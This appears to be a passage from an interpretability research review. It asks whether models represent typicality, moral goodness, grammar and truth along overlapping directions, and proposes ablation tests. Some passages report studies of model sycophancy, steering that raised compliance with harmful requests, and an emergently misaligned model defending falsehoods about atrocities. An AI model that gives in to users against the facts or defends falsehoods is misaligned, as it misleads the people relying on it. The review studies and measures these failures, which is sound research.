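They tested this in Qwen2.5 7B using perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with the model's grammar ratings but only −0.15 with its moral ratings, which was not significant. It therefore cannot explain much of the link between the two. The standard formula for a partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable, shows this. With the raw correlation of 0.48 from one run of the experiment, it gives

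(0.48 − 0.15 × 0.59) / √((1 − 0.15²)(1 − 0.59²)) ≈ 0.49

which is also the figure the researchers report. They then selected versions of the sentences that had similar perplexity at every level of grammatical error. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

The appendix applies the control only to moral and grammatical value, but the main text also cites it for the overlap between moral and economic value.

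Perplexity also measures how rare the wording is, not how rare the act is. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" describes a rare act in ordinary wording. Adding grammatical errors would raise the sentence's perplexity without making the act any rarer. Sentences matched for perplexity can therefore still describe acts that differ in typicality.

The acts provide some evidence against typicality as the explanation, because many of the good ones are as unusual as the bad ones. If models gave low grammar ratings to anything atypical, donating a kidney should lower the rating about as much as selling counterfeit cancer medication. But Qwen2.5 7B gave a very high grammar rating to the sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. So moral goodness probably affects grammar ratings independently of typicality, but the ratings don't measure how close its direction is to a direction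 for typicality.

The appendix also shows that moral goodness is hard to separate from pleasantness. When Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for both, the correlation was 1.00. The researchers then wrote new sentences that put pleasant details beside immoral acts and unpleasant details beside moral ones, but this reduced the correlation only to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammar ratings of the new sentences still had a correlation of 0.30 after the researchers adjusted for pleasantness.

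They also tested morally neutral scenes, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat. Across 11 models, grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with valence and 0.37 with morality. The results for price ratings were less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, they correlated more strongly with valence (0.85) than with morality (0.73). Pleasantness and moral goodness can therefore affect other judgements differently, which is another reason not to treat Lepori and colleagues' valence result as a result about moral goodness.

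### Grammatical goodness against likelihood and plausibility

The most thorough comparison within the same models concerns grammatical goodness. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted difference-of-means directions to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether these directions instead tracked likelihood, plausibility or another property that makes a sentence acceptable.

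To test whether the original directions mainly tracked likelihood, they reversed its usual relationship with grammaticality. They fitted new directions to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. The new directions should have failed if likelihood was the main signal, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.19 percentage points.

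Li and Kim tested whether directions fitted to grammaticality transferred to plausibility and other properties, and the reverse. The datasets for these other properties included sentences about events of differing plausibility, true and false statements, and ratings from Tuckute and colleagues' collection. A direction counted as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than directions fitted to shuffled labels, by at least 5 per cent. Directions fitted to one grammatical dataset succeeded on other grammatical datasets 55.9 per cent of the time, but on the other properties only 11.2 per cent of the time. Directions fitted to the other properties succeeded on grammar 11.5 per cent of the time. A few datasets accounted for most of the transfer between grammar and the other properties.

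Finally, they subtracted the overlap from the grammaticality direction θ. If φ is a direction for another property, the new direction is

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

Subtracting φ barely affected how well the directions classified grammar. When φ was instead an average of other grammaticality directions, the directions could no longer be used to detect grammar after the subtraction, so the method can remove a property when the overlap is large.

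But when the overlap is small, the subtraction removes very little. If θ and φ have a cosine of 0.3, θ′ keeps √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95 per cent, of the original length. The result therefore mostly confirms that the directions were not close before the subtraction. Li and Kim also changed only the probe, not the activations of a running model, so their study doesn't show whether steering a model toward grammatical sentences would also make its output more plausible.

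### Why some overlap is likely

Grammaticality and plausibility may be easier to separate than typicality and moral goodness, because people rarely confuse the first two but often blend the second two when they judge what is normal. Some evidence suggests that directions in models overlap where human judgements do. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) compared 28 scales, including good–bad, kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using people's ratings of 301 words. For each scale, they computed a direction in the model's input embeddings from ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful".

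In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.05, but many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3. The more strongly two scales correlated in people's ratings, the larger the cosine between their directions tended to be (correlation of 0.76).

These overlaps also predicted the side effects of moving a word along one scale. When the researchers moved the embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful", the model became more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel". Across pairs of scales, the side effect was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but still substantial.

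If typicality and goodness follow the same pattern, their directions should have a modest positive cosine similarity, and steering one should shift the other by a predictable amount. This is an extrapolation, because Kozlowski and colleagues don't discuss a scale from common to rare, and they studied the embeddings of single words, before any layer had processed them. "Kidney" and "donate" could each have an ordinary embedding even if the model represents donating a kidney to a stranger as very unusual.

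A correction for covariance like the one Park and colleagues proposed reduced the average correlation between the model's projections and people's ratings by about 20 per cent. The correction might remove overlap that is part of how the model represents typicality and goodness, so a study of the two should report the cosine both with and without it.

### Tips, messes, cars and snakes

A direct test needs acts that vary independently in typicality and moral goodness. Changing only the last word keeps the wording closely matched:

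| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Common | The customer left the waiter a tip | The customer left the waiter a mess |
| Rare | The customer left the waiter a car | The customer left the waiter a snake |

Researchers would need many such situations and separate groups of people to rate them. One group could estimate how many customers in a hundred would do each act, and another could rate how right or wrong it is. The first question measures frequency rather than typicality, so a third group could rate how typical each act is of customers. If the typicality ratings depend partly on goodness, the researchers could at least see how much.

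Crossing typicality and goodness does not remove every confounder. A car is a much more generous gift than a tip, and a snake is worse than a mess. If the rare acts are always more extreme, the typicality direction may partly represent how much is at stake morally. Adding rare acts with low stakes, such as leaving the waiter a poem or a dead moth, would help separate rarity from moral stakes. Word probability is another confounder, since "tip" is much more likely than "snake" after "left the waiter a". Li and Kim's method would work here too, with common acts in unlikely wording and rare acts in likely wording.

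The number of examples matters more for measuring the angle between two directions than for classification. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as comforting and tormenting. They fitted a difference-of-means direction to each concept pair in three families of models. With 8 stories per side, the directions had median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories. But two directions for the same concept pair, fitted to different stories, had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the median cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

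Such noise makes different concepts look more separate than they are. If r₁ is the cosine between two independent estimates of the first direction, r₂ is the same for the second, and the errors are unrelated, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

A true cosine of 0.5 would appear as about 0.2 with 8 stories per side and about 0.46 with 128. A small study could therefore report nearly perpendicular directions for typicality and goodness just because it had too few examples.

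Closely matched wording makes this problem worse. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions took more stories to stabilise when the two sides used similar words. Egoism against altruism and truthfulness against lying were among the slowest 5 per cent of pairs to stabilise in every model family. The stories in that study were a few hundred words long, so single sentences might require even more examples. Generating more examples would be cheap, since 2,000 stories for one pair of concepts cost about 48 cents. Human ratings would account for most of the expense, and they would still be necessary because a model asked for unusual acts might mostly write about bad ones.

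The researchers would fit both directions to half of the situations and test them on the other half, keeping all four versions of each situation in the same half. They should record the activations before asking any question, so that neither direction can represent an upcoming "yes" answer. They should also repeat the measurements at every layer.

Researchers would then ask the model how common and how right each act is, first normally and then with each direction ablated in turn. To ablate a direction, they would replace the activation's projection onto it with the average projection. They would ablate random directions as a control.

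### What each outcome would look like

A simple model shows what to expect. Let the activation for an act be

x = T·t + G·g + noise

where T is 1 for common acts and −1 for rare ones, and G is 1 for good acts and −1 for bad ones. The directions t and g have length 1 and a cosine of c, and the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The projection on the typicality direction is then x·t = T + cG + noise. Suppose that the model also uses x·t to judge typicality and x·g to judge goodness.

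The numbers in the next table are invented results from this model, not measurements. The "goodness gap" is the difference between the average goodness judgements for good and bad acts, and the "typicality gap" is the difference between the average typicality judgements for common and rare acts.

| Invented result | Separate (c = 0) | Partly overlapping (c = 0.5) | Single (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
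| Typicality projection: tip | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Typicality projection: mess | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Typicality projection: car | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Typicality projection: snake | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| AUROC of typicality projection, common against rare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of typicality projection, good against bad | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Typicality gap left after ablating typicality | 0% | 0% | 0% |
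| Goodness gap left after ablating typicality | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Typicality gap left after ablating goodness | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Goodness gap left after ablating goodness | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 75 per cent comes from the geometry. Leaving out the noise, ablating t changes the goodness projection from G + cT to

(G + cT) − c(T + cG) = (1 − c²)G

In the partly overlapping case, where c = 0.5, a quarter of the goodness gap and all the influence of typicality disappear. These two changes nearly cancel out in the AUROC of the goodness judgement, which measures how well the model ranks good acts above bad ones and falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Researchers would need to compare the sizes of the gaps to notice the overlap.

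The single representation gives the mess and the car the same score. A model that used only this representation would judge that customers leave waiters cars as often as they leave messes. Capable models are unlikely to make that mistake, so complete overlap throughout a network is implausible. Complete overlap could still occur at particular layers or affect quick judgements, so measuring c at each layer is more useful than asking whether the whole network shows it.

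The two properties could also be separate in the activations but combine later. Suppose that c = 0 but the model's goodness judgement is x·g + 0.5(x·t). The angle and both readouts would match the "separate" column, and ablating typicality would leave the whole goodness gap. But the judgement would be one point higher for common acts than for equally good rare ones, and the ablation would remove this difference. Researchers should therefore compare goodness judgements for common and rare acts as well as for good and bad ones.

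A result of 100 per cent is meaningful only if the ablation also removes the judgement it targets. In *Value Entanglement*, ordinary ablation of the moral direction did not reliably do this.

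## Consequences for steering honesty and diagnosing distortion

A developer who wants more honest answers can add a truth direction to a model's activations. If that direction overlaps with one for moral goodness, the same push also changes how good things appear to the later layers. Let t and g be the two directions, each with length 1, and let their cosine be 0.4. Adding 5 units along t gives

g·(x + 5t) = g·x + 5 × 0.4 = g·x + 2

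so the goodness projection rises by 2, although nothing in the text has become any better. The usual remedy is to subtract the overlap before steering:

t′ = t − 0.4g

g·t′ = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0

t·t′ = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84

Adding 5t′ does not change the goodness projection and raises the truth projection by 4.2 instead of 5. This loss is small, and adding 5.95t′ instead would recover it. But the loss grows quickly as the overlap increases. At a cosine of 0.9, only 19 per cent of the gain on truth would remain.

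### When subtracting the overlap is a mistake

The subtraction does harm if the model relies on the part that the two directions share. Imagine that both contain a common direction s, perhaps for whether a statement deserves endorsement, and that each also has a part of its own:

t = 0.632s + 0.775a

g = 0.632s + 0.775b

where s, a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine of t and g is again 0.4. Adding 5t moves the activation by 3.2 units along s, but adding 5t′ moves it by only 1.9 units along s and by −1.5 units along b. If later layers use s alone to decide whether to give a truthful answer, the corrected vector loses 40 per cent of its effect, not the 16 per cent that the truth projection suggests.

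The correction also leaves the shared part in place. It cancels the shared part's effect on the goodness projection by pushing the model away from b, the part specific to goodness. A moral judgement that depends on b would therefore get worse even though the projection stayed the same.

Subtracting g also fails if the overlap came from the training sentences. If the good acts in the dataset mostly appeared in true statements, g partly encodes truth, and subtracting it removes some of the truth signal for no benefit.

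Even a well-chosen subtraction only makes the vectors perpendicular at one layer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how well the angle between steering vectors predicts changes in the output. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and empathy, and had another language model score the responses on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these effects, and the best of several corrected versions of the cosine explained 23 per cent.

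One reason is that side effects often depend on which trait is steered, and a cosine can't capture this because it is symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs where both were significant.

This seems to conflict with Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that side effects were roughly proportional to the cosine. But they moved the embeddings of single words and measured word associations, whereas Ong and colleagues scored whole responses. Much of the change in those responses was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which the angle between two specific directions would not predict.

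Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how the intervening layers change the steering direction. Using only ordinary text, they fitted a linear map W from the steered layer to a later one. They then calculated (Wv)·r, where v is the steering direction and r is a probe for the other behaviour at the later layer. For the largest predicted effects, this gave the right sign 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. A developer worried about goodness should therefore check both the angle between t and g at the steered layer and what t maps to several layers later.

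### What changes besides honesty

Honesty steering goes back to two methods from 2023. Inference-time intervention, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, shifts the outputs of attention heads that distinguish true answers from false ones. Representation engineering, by Andy Zou and colleagues, finds directions for broad concepts such as honesty and steers along them.

Steering of this kind can work as intended. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the method. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, so a model can score well even if those beliefs are false.

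A model can become more accurate without becoming less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-3 toward truthfulness improved its answers both before and after a user objected, but hardly changed how often it gave in to the objection. When steered against sycophancy, the model wrongly reversed its answers far less often, with little change in accuracy. The two steering directions overlapped only partly.

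Steering against sycophancy can also reduce agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured this by presenting both sides of each topic. On one group of opinion questions, steering cut agreement by 92 per cent for one side and 75 per cent for the other. It also cut agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 20 per cent, which is a loss of honesty. The model almost never agreed with incorrect ones even before steering, so a test using only those would have missed the problem.

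A better contrast may avoid some of this. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used separate directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. In Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophancy moderately and barely changed genuine agreement. In longer conversations, its effect on sycophancy was 13 times that of the genuine-agreement direction, and neither direction changed how much the model praised the user.

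Steering a model toward truthfulness can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found this effect and traced it to attention heads involved in both truthfulness and refusal.

The broadest set of measurements concerns hallucination, which is related to dishonesty but distinct from it. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured side effects on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Political views shifted much more, from 28 per cent to the left to 25 per cent to the right, depending on the model. Steering Llama against claims that contradict a supplied text also made it more biased, less accurate on commonsense moral questions and more willing to comply with harmful requests. This happened even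 when the researchers steered only on prompts that resembled the target material.

Of these results, the moral one comes closest to showing that truth steering affects goodness, but the steering didn't target truth exactly. Some of the supplied texts assert falsehoods, and the model's answers are scored as correct only if they follow the text, so a direction fitted to these examples may represent following what a document says. The 18 datasets also include no estimates of how people behave, so they can't show whether steering changes what a model treats as typical.

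*AntiPaSTO* (2026) includes a simple control that other studies could adopt. It asks the steered model arbitrary questions whose answers honesty should not affect, such as whether to choose blue as a favourite colour. If steering makes the model say "yes" more often to these questions too, the vector probably pushes toward affirmation in general, as the Valence-Assent Axis may have done when it distorted models' reasoning. Developers should also compare steering with prompting the model to be honest. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no steering method beat prompting on both effectiveness and side effects, averaged over eleven kinds of side effect.

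### Believed in 1882, false today

A truthful model still needs to represent what people commonly believe, for example to write a historical novel. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggests that steering toward truth need not disturb that information. The researchers chose 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each, they had a language model write 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 that the character would have rejected.

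The believed and rejected statements are all false today, so a probe cannot use truth to tell them apart. A linear probe still separated them with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. The truth probe gave an average score of 0.41 to statements that were true both then and now, −1.10 to the believed falsehoods and −0.97 to the rejected ones. It therefore did not score falsehoods typical of their era as truer than rejected ones, which is better evidence that the two directions are separate than the near-zero cosine.

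At the layer where the truth and era-belief directions are nearly orthogonal, adding 5 units along the truth direction would change the era-belief projection by only about 0.015. Separating the directions also makes it possible to check whether a model that voices an old error is only playing a role. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as characters with false beliefs raised those beliefs by only 0.05. The model defended 14.2 per cent of these claims when challenged.

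Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect. In an emergently misaligned version of Llama, the truth scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false statements in its own test. A more intensive form of character training was harder to classify, because the model defended 62 per cent of the characters' false beliefs but the truth scores of those beliefs rose by only about 0.12. Neither behaviour nor the probe alone would have been enough to identify all three cases.

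The choice of sentences weakens the evidence for two separate directions. The instructions for writing believed falsehoods specified superseded theories and common misconceptions, while those for rejected falsehoods specified fabricated historical claims, among other things, so the era probe may partly have learned to distinguish these types of claim. The researchers also acknowledge that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood. They didn't steer along either direction, so the directions' causal effects remain untested.

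Retraining can also move the truth direction. The direction fitted after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, so a developer who retrains a model should refit the steering vector.

### A test with a lost wallet

Value-driven distortion is a shift in a factual answer away from what is true and toward what is desirable. Researchers can look for it by comparing three answers from the same model. One example, with invented numbers, is the question of what people do when they find a lost wallet.

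1. **Reported average.** Asked what percentage of people return a lost wallet, the model says 50.
2. **Ideal.** Asked what percentage should, it says 100.
3. **Sample.** The model continues a story in which an ordinary person finds a wallet. Over 1,000 runs, the person returns it 80 per cent of the time.

The normalised shift used for GPT-4's samples is then

(50 − 80) / (50 − 100) = 0.6

so the sample has moved 60 per cent of the way from the average to the ideal. That doesn't show that goodness caused the shift. People may write more stories about honest finders than about dishonest ones, in which case the model would reproduce the bias of its training text without drawing on any representation of goodness.

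The next step is to ask all three questions again after ablating a direction for moral goodness that was fitted to unrelated acts. The ablation sets every projection onto that direction to the average. The table shows four possible results.

| Invented result | Average | Ideal | Sample | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 50 | 100 | 80 | The sample leans toward the ideal |
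| Sample returns to the average | 50 | 60 | 50 | The goodness direction carried the shift, and the average does not depend on it |
| Only the ideal falls | 50 | 60 | 80 | The shift came from something else, such as the stories in the training text |
| Nothing changes | 50 | 100 | 80 | The ablation did not remove goodness, so the test says nothing |
| Average and sample both fall | 35 | 60 | 35 | Goodness had raised the reported average too, or the ablation damaged the estimate |

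Interpreting the last row requires evidence from outside the model. If 35 per cent of people returned wallets in field experiments, the ablation would have corrected a distortion that comparing the model's own answers could not detect. If 50 per cent did, the ablation would have made an accurate estimate wrong, perhaps because the goodness and typicality directions overlap.

The test also needs controls. The ablation shouldn't change an answer with no moral content, such as the percentage of wallets that are black, and ablating random directions shouldn't move the sample to the average. Someone should also read the stories, because the ablation could lower the number of returned wallets just by making the stories incoherent.

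In the closest existing result, price ratings improved after Cho, Li and Leshinskaya reversed the moral component of the activations. They also tried ordinary ablation, but it did not work, which corresponds to the row where nothing changes.

### Why a null result is weak

Several directions may each carry some or all of the information about goodness. Removing one might then leave the sample near 80 per cent even if goodness caused the whole shift from 50 per cent. In log odds, that shift is from 0 to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If three directions each contribute a third of it, removing one leaves log odds of 0.92, or a return rate of 72 per cent. If two directions carry the same information and later layers respond to whichever is stronger, removing one leaves the rate at 80 per cent.

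A fall in the ideal wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might use one carrier to judge what people should do and another to write the story. Such duplication is common enough to take seriously, as with the valence axis in Qwen3-4B. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) also found that removing the best-known refusal direction from a steering vector only partly undid the vector's harm to safety. Removing a direction learned for that purpose worked much better.

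Researchers could remove one goodness direction after another until a new probe can no longer tell good acts from bad ones. But each removal also removes part of anything that overlaps with that direction, including typicality. Researchers could also use a gentler test, steering upward along the goodness direction. If the sample rises toward 100 while the reported average stays at 50, the direction can shift the sample, although it may not have done so in the original run.

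### Whether activations hold more than the answers

Reading a model's activations is only worthwhile if they provide information that its answers do not. In one encouraging early result, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained a linear classifier on activations at the exact words of an answer. It detected errors better than existing methods but did not generalise across skills.

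*Revealing economic facts* (2025) is closer to the wallet question because it concerns numerical estimates. A linear model fitted to a language model's activations often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The linear model had the advantage of learning from a few dozen correct values, but the researchers also improved on the written answers without using any correct values for the statistic in question.

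The size of such advantages depends on which of the model's outputs is used for comparison. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by averaging the difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions. Choosing the answer with the highest projection onto this direction beat choosing the one with the most probable text by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks. But an answer's text can be improbable just because its wording is unusual, a problem avoided by having the model pick a lettered option. In the October 2026 results, the direction beat text probability in 34 of 36 tests of knowledge but scored below the best lettered output in all 36. On these tests, the activations mostly held no more knowledge than the model could already express in its output.

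TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, was the exception, so activations may hold extra information specifically when the popular answer is false. But the direction could also reflect how the benchmark's true answers tend to be worded.

Another study from October 2026, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found small but real gains from adding activations to a detector that already used the models' outputs. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the detector was already close to perfect, the AUROC rose by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama.

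Probes may partly measure something that isn't specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) tested how well a model's own activations and those of other models predict whether it will answer correctly. On standard evaluations, the other models' activations worked about as well, so the probes may have mostly measured how hard each question was. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. Some false answers produce activations much like those of true ones, so a value-driven error would be hard to detect if the model recalled the right facts and then distorted its answer.

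The findings against truth probes also have limits. In *Not One Belief*, a probe followed whichever answer the model kept, but this pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other models tested.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mixed results. Activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from features of the prompt. Correctness depends on both the answer and the world, and a model need not represent how the two relate. But the model's computation determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its activations must encode that outcome somewhere. By the same reasoning, a test for value-driven distortion is more likely to work than a general error detector, because whether goodness influenced an answer is also a fact about the model's computation.

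*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how internal readings can locate the cause of an error even when they add little information. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.887. Those scores ranked the conclusions well but all favoured "YES", and a single threshold correction raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

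This supports the sceptics, because most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output scores. But comparing the probe with those scores also identified the fault, and the comparison can separate three problems:

- **A bad threshold.** The output scores rank the answers correctly but all fall on one side. Recalibration can fix this.
- **Unused information.** The probe succeeds but the output scores are at chance. A repair has to change something inside the model.
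- **Missing information.** Both are near chance, as when Villuri and colleagues asked the model to follow long paths on a grid. Neither recalibration nor steering can recover an answer that the model never computed.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) similarly used activations to distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that doesn't have it.

In the wallet example, asking the model directly is enough to get its estimate of how many people return wallets, which is 50. The three answers don't show how the sample came out 30 points higher. Reading activations at successive layers could show where the story begins to depart from the estimate, and ablating the goodness direction at those layers could test whether it is responsible.
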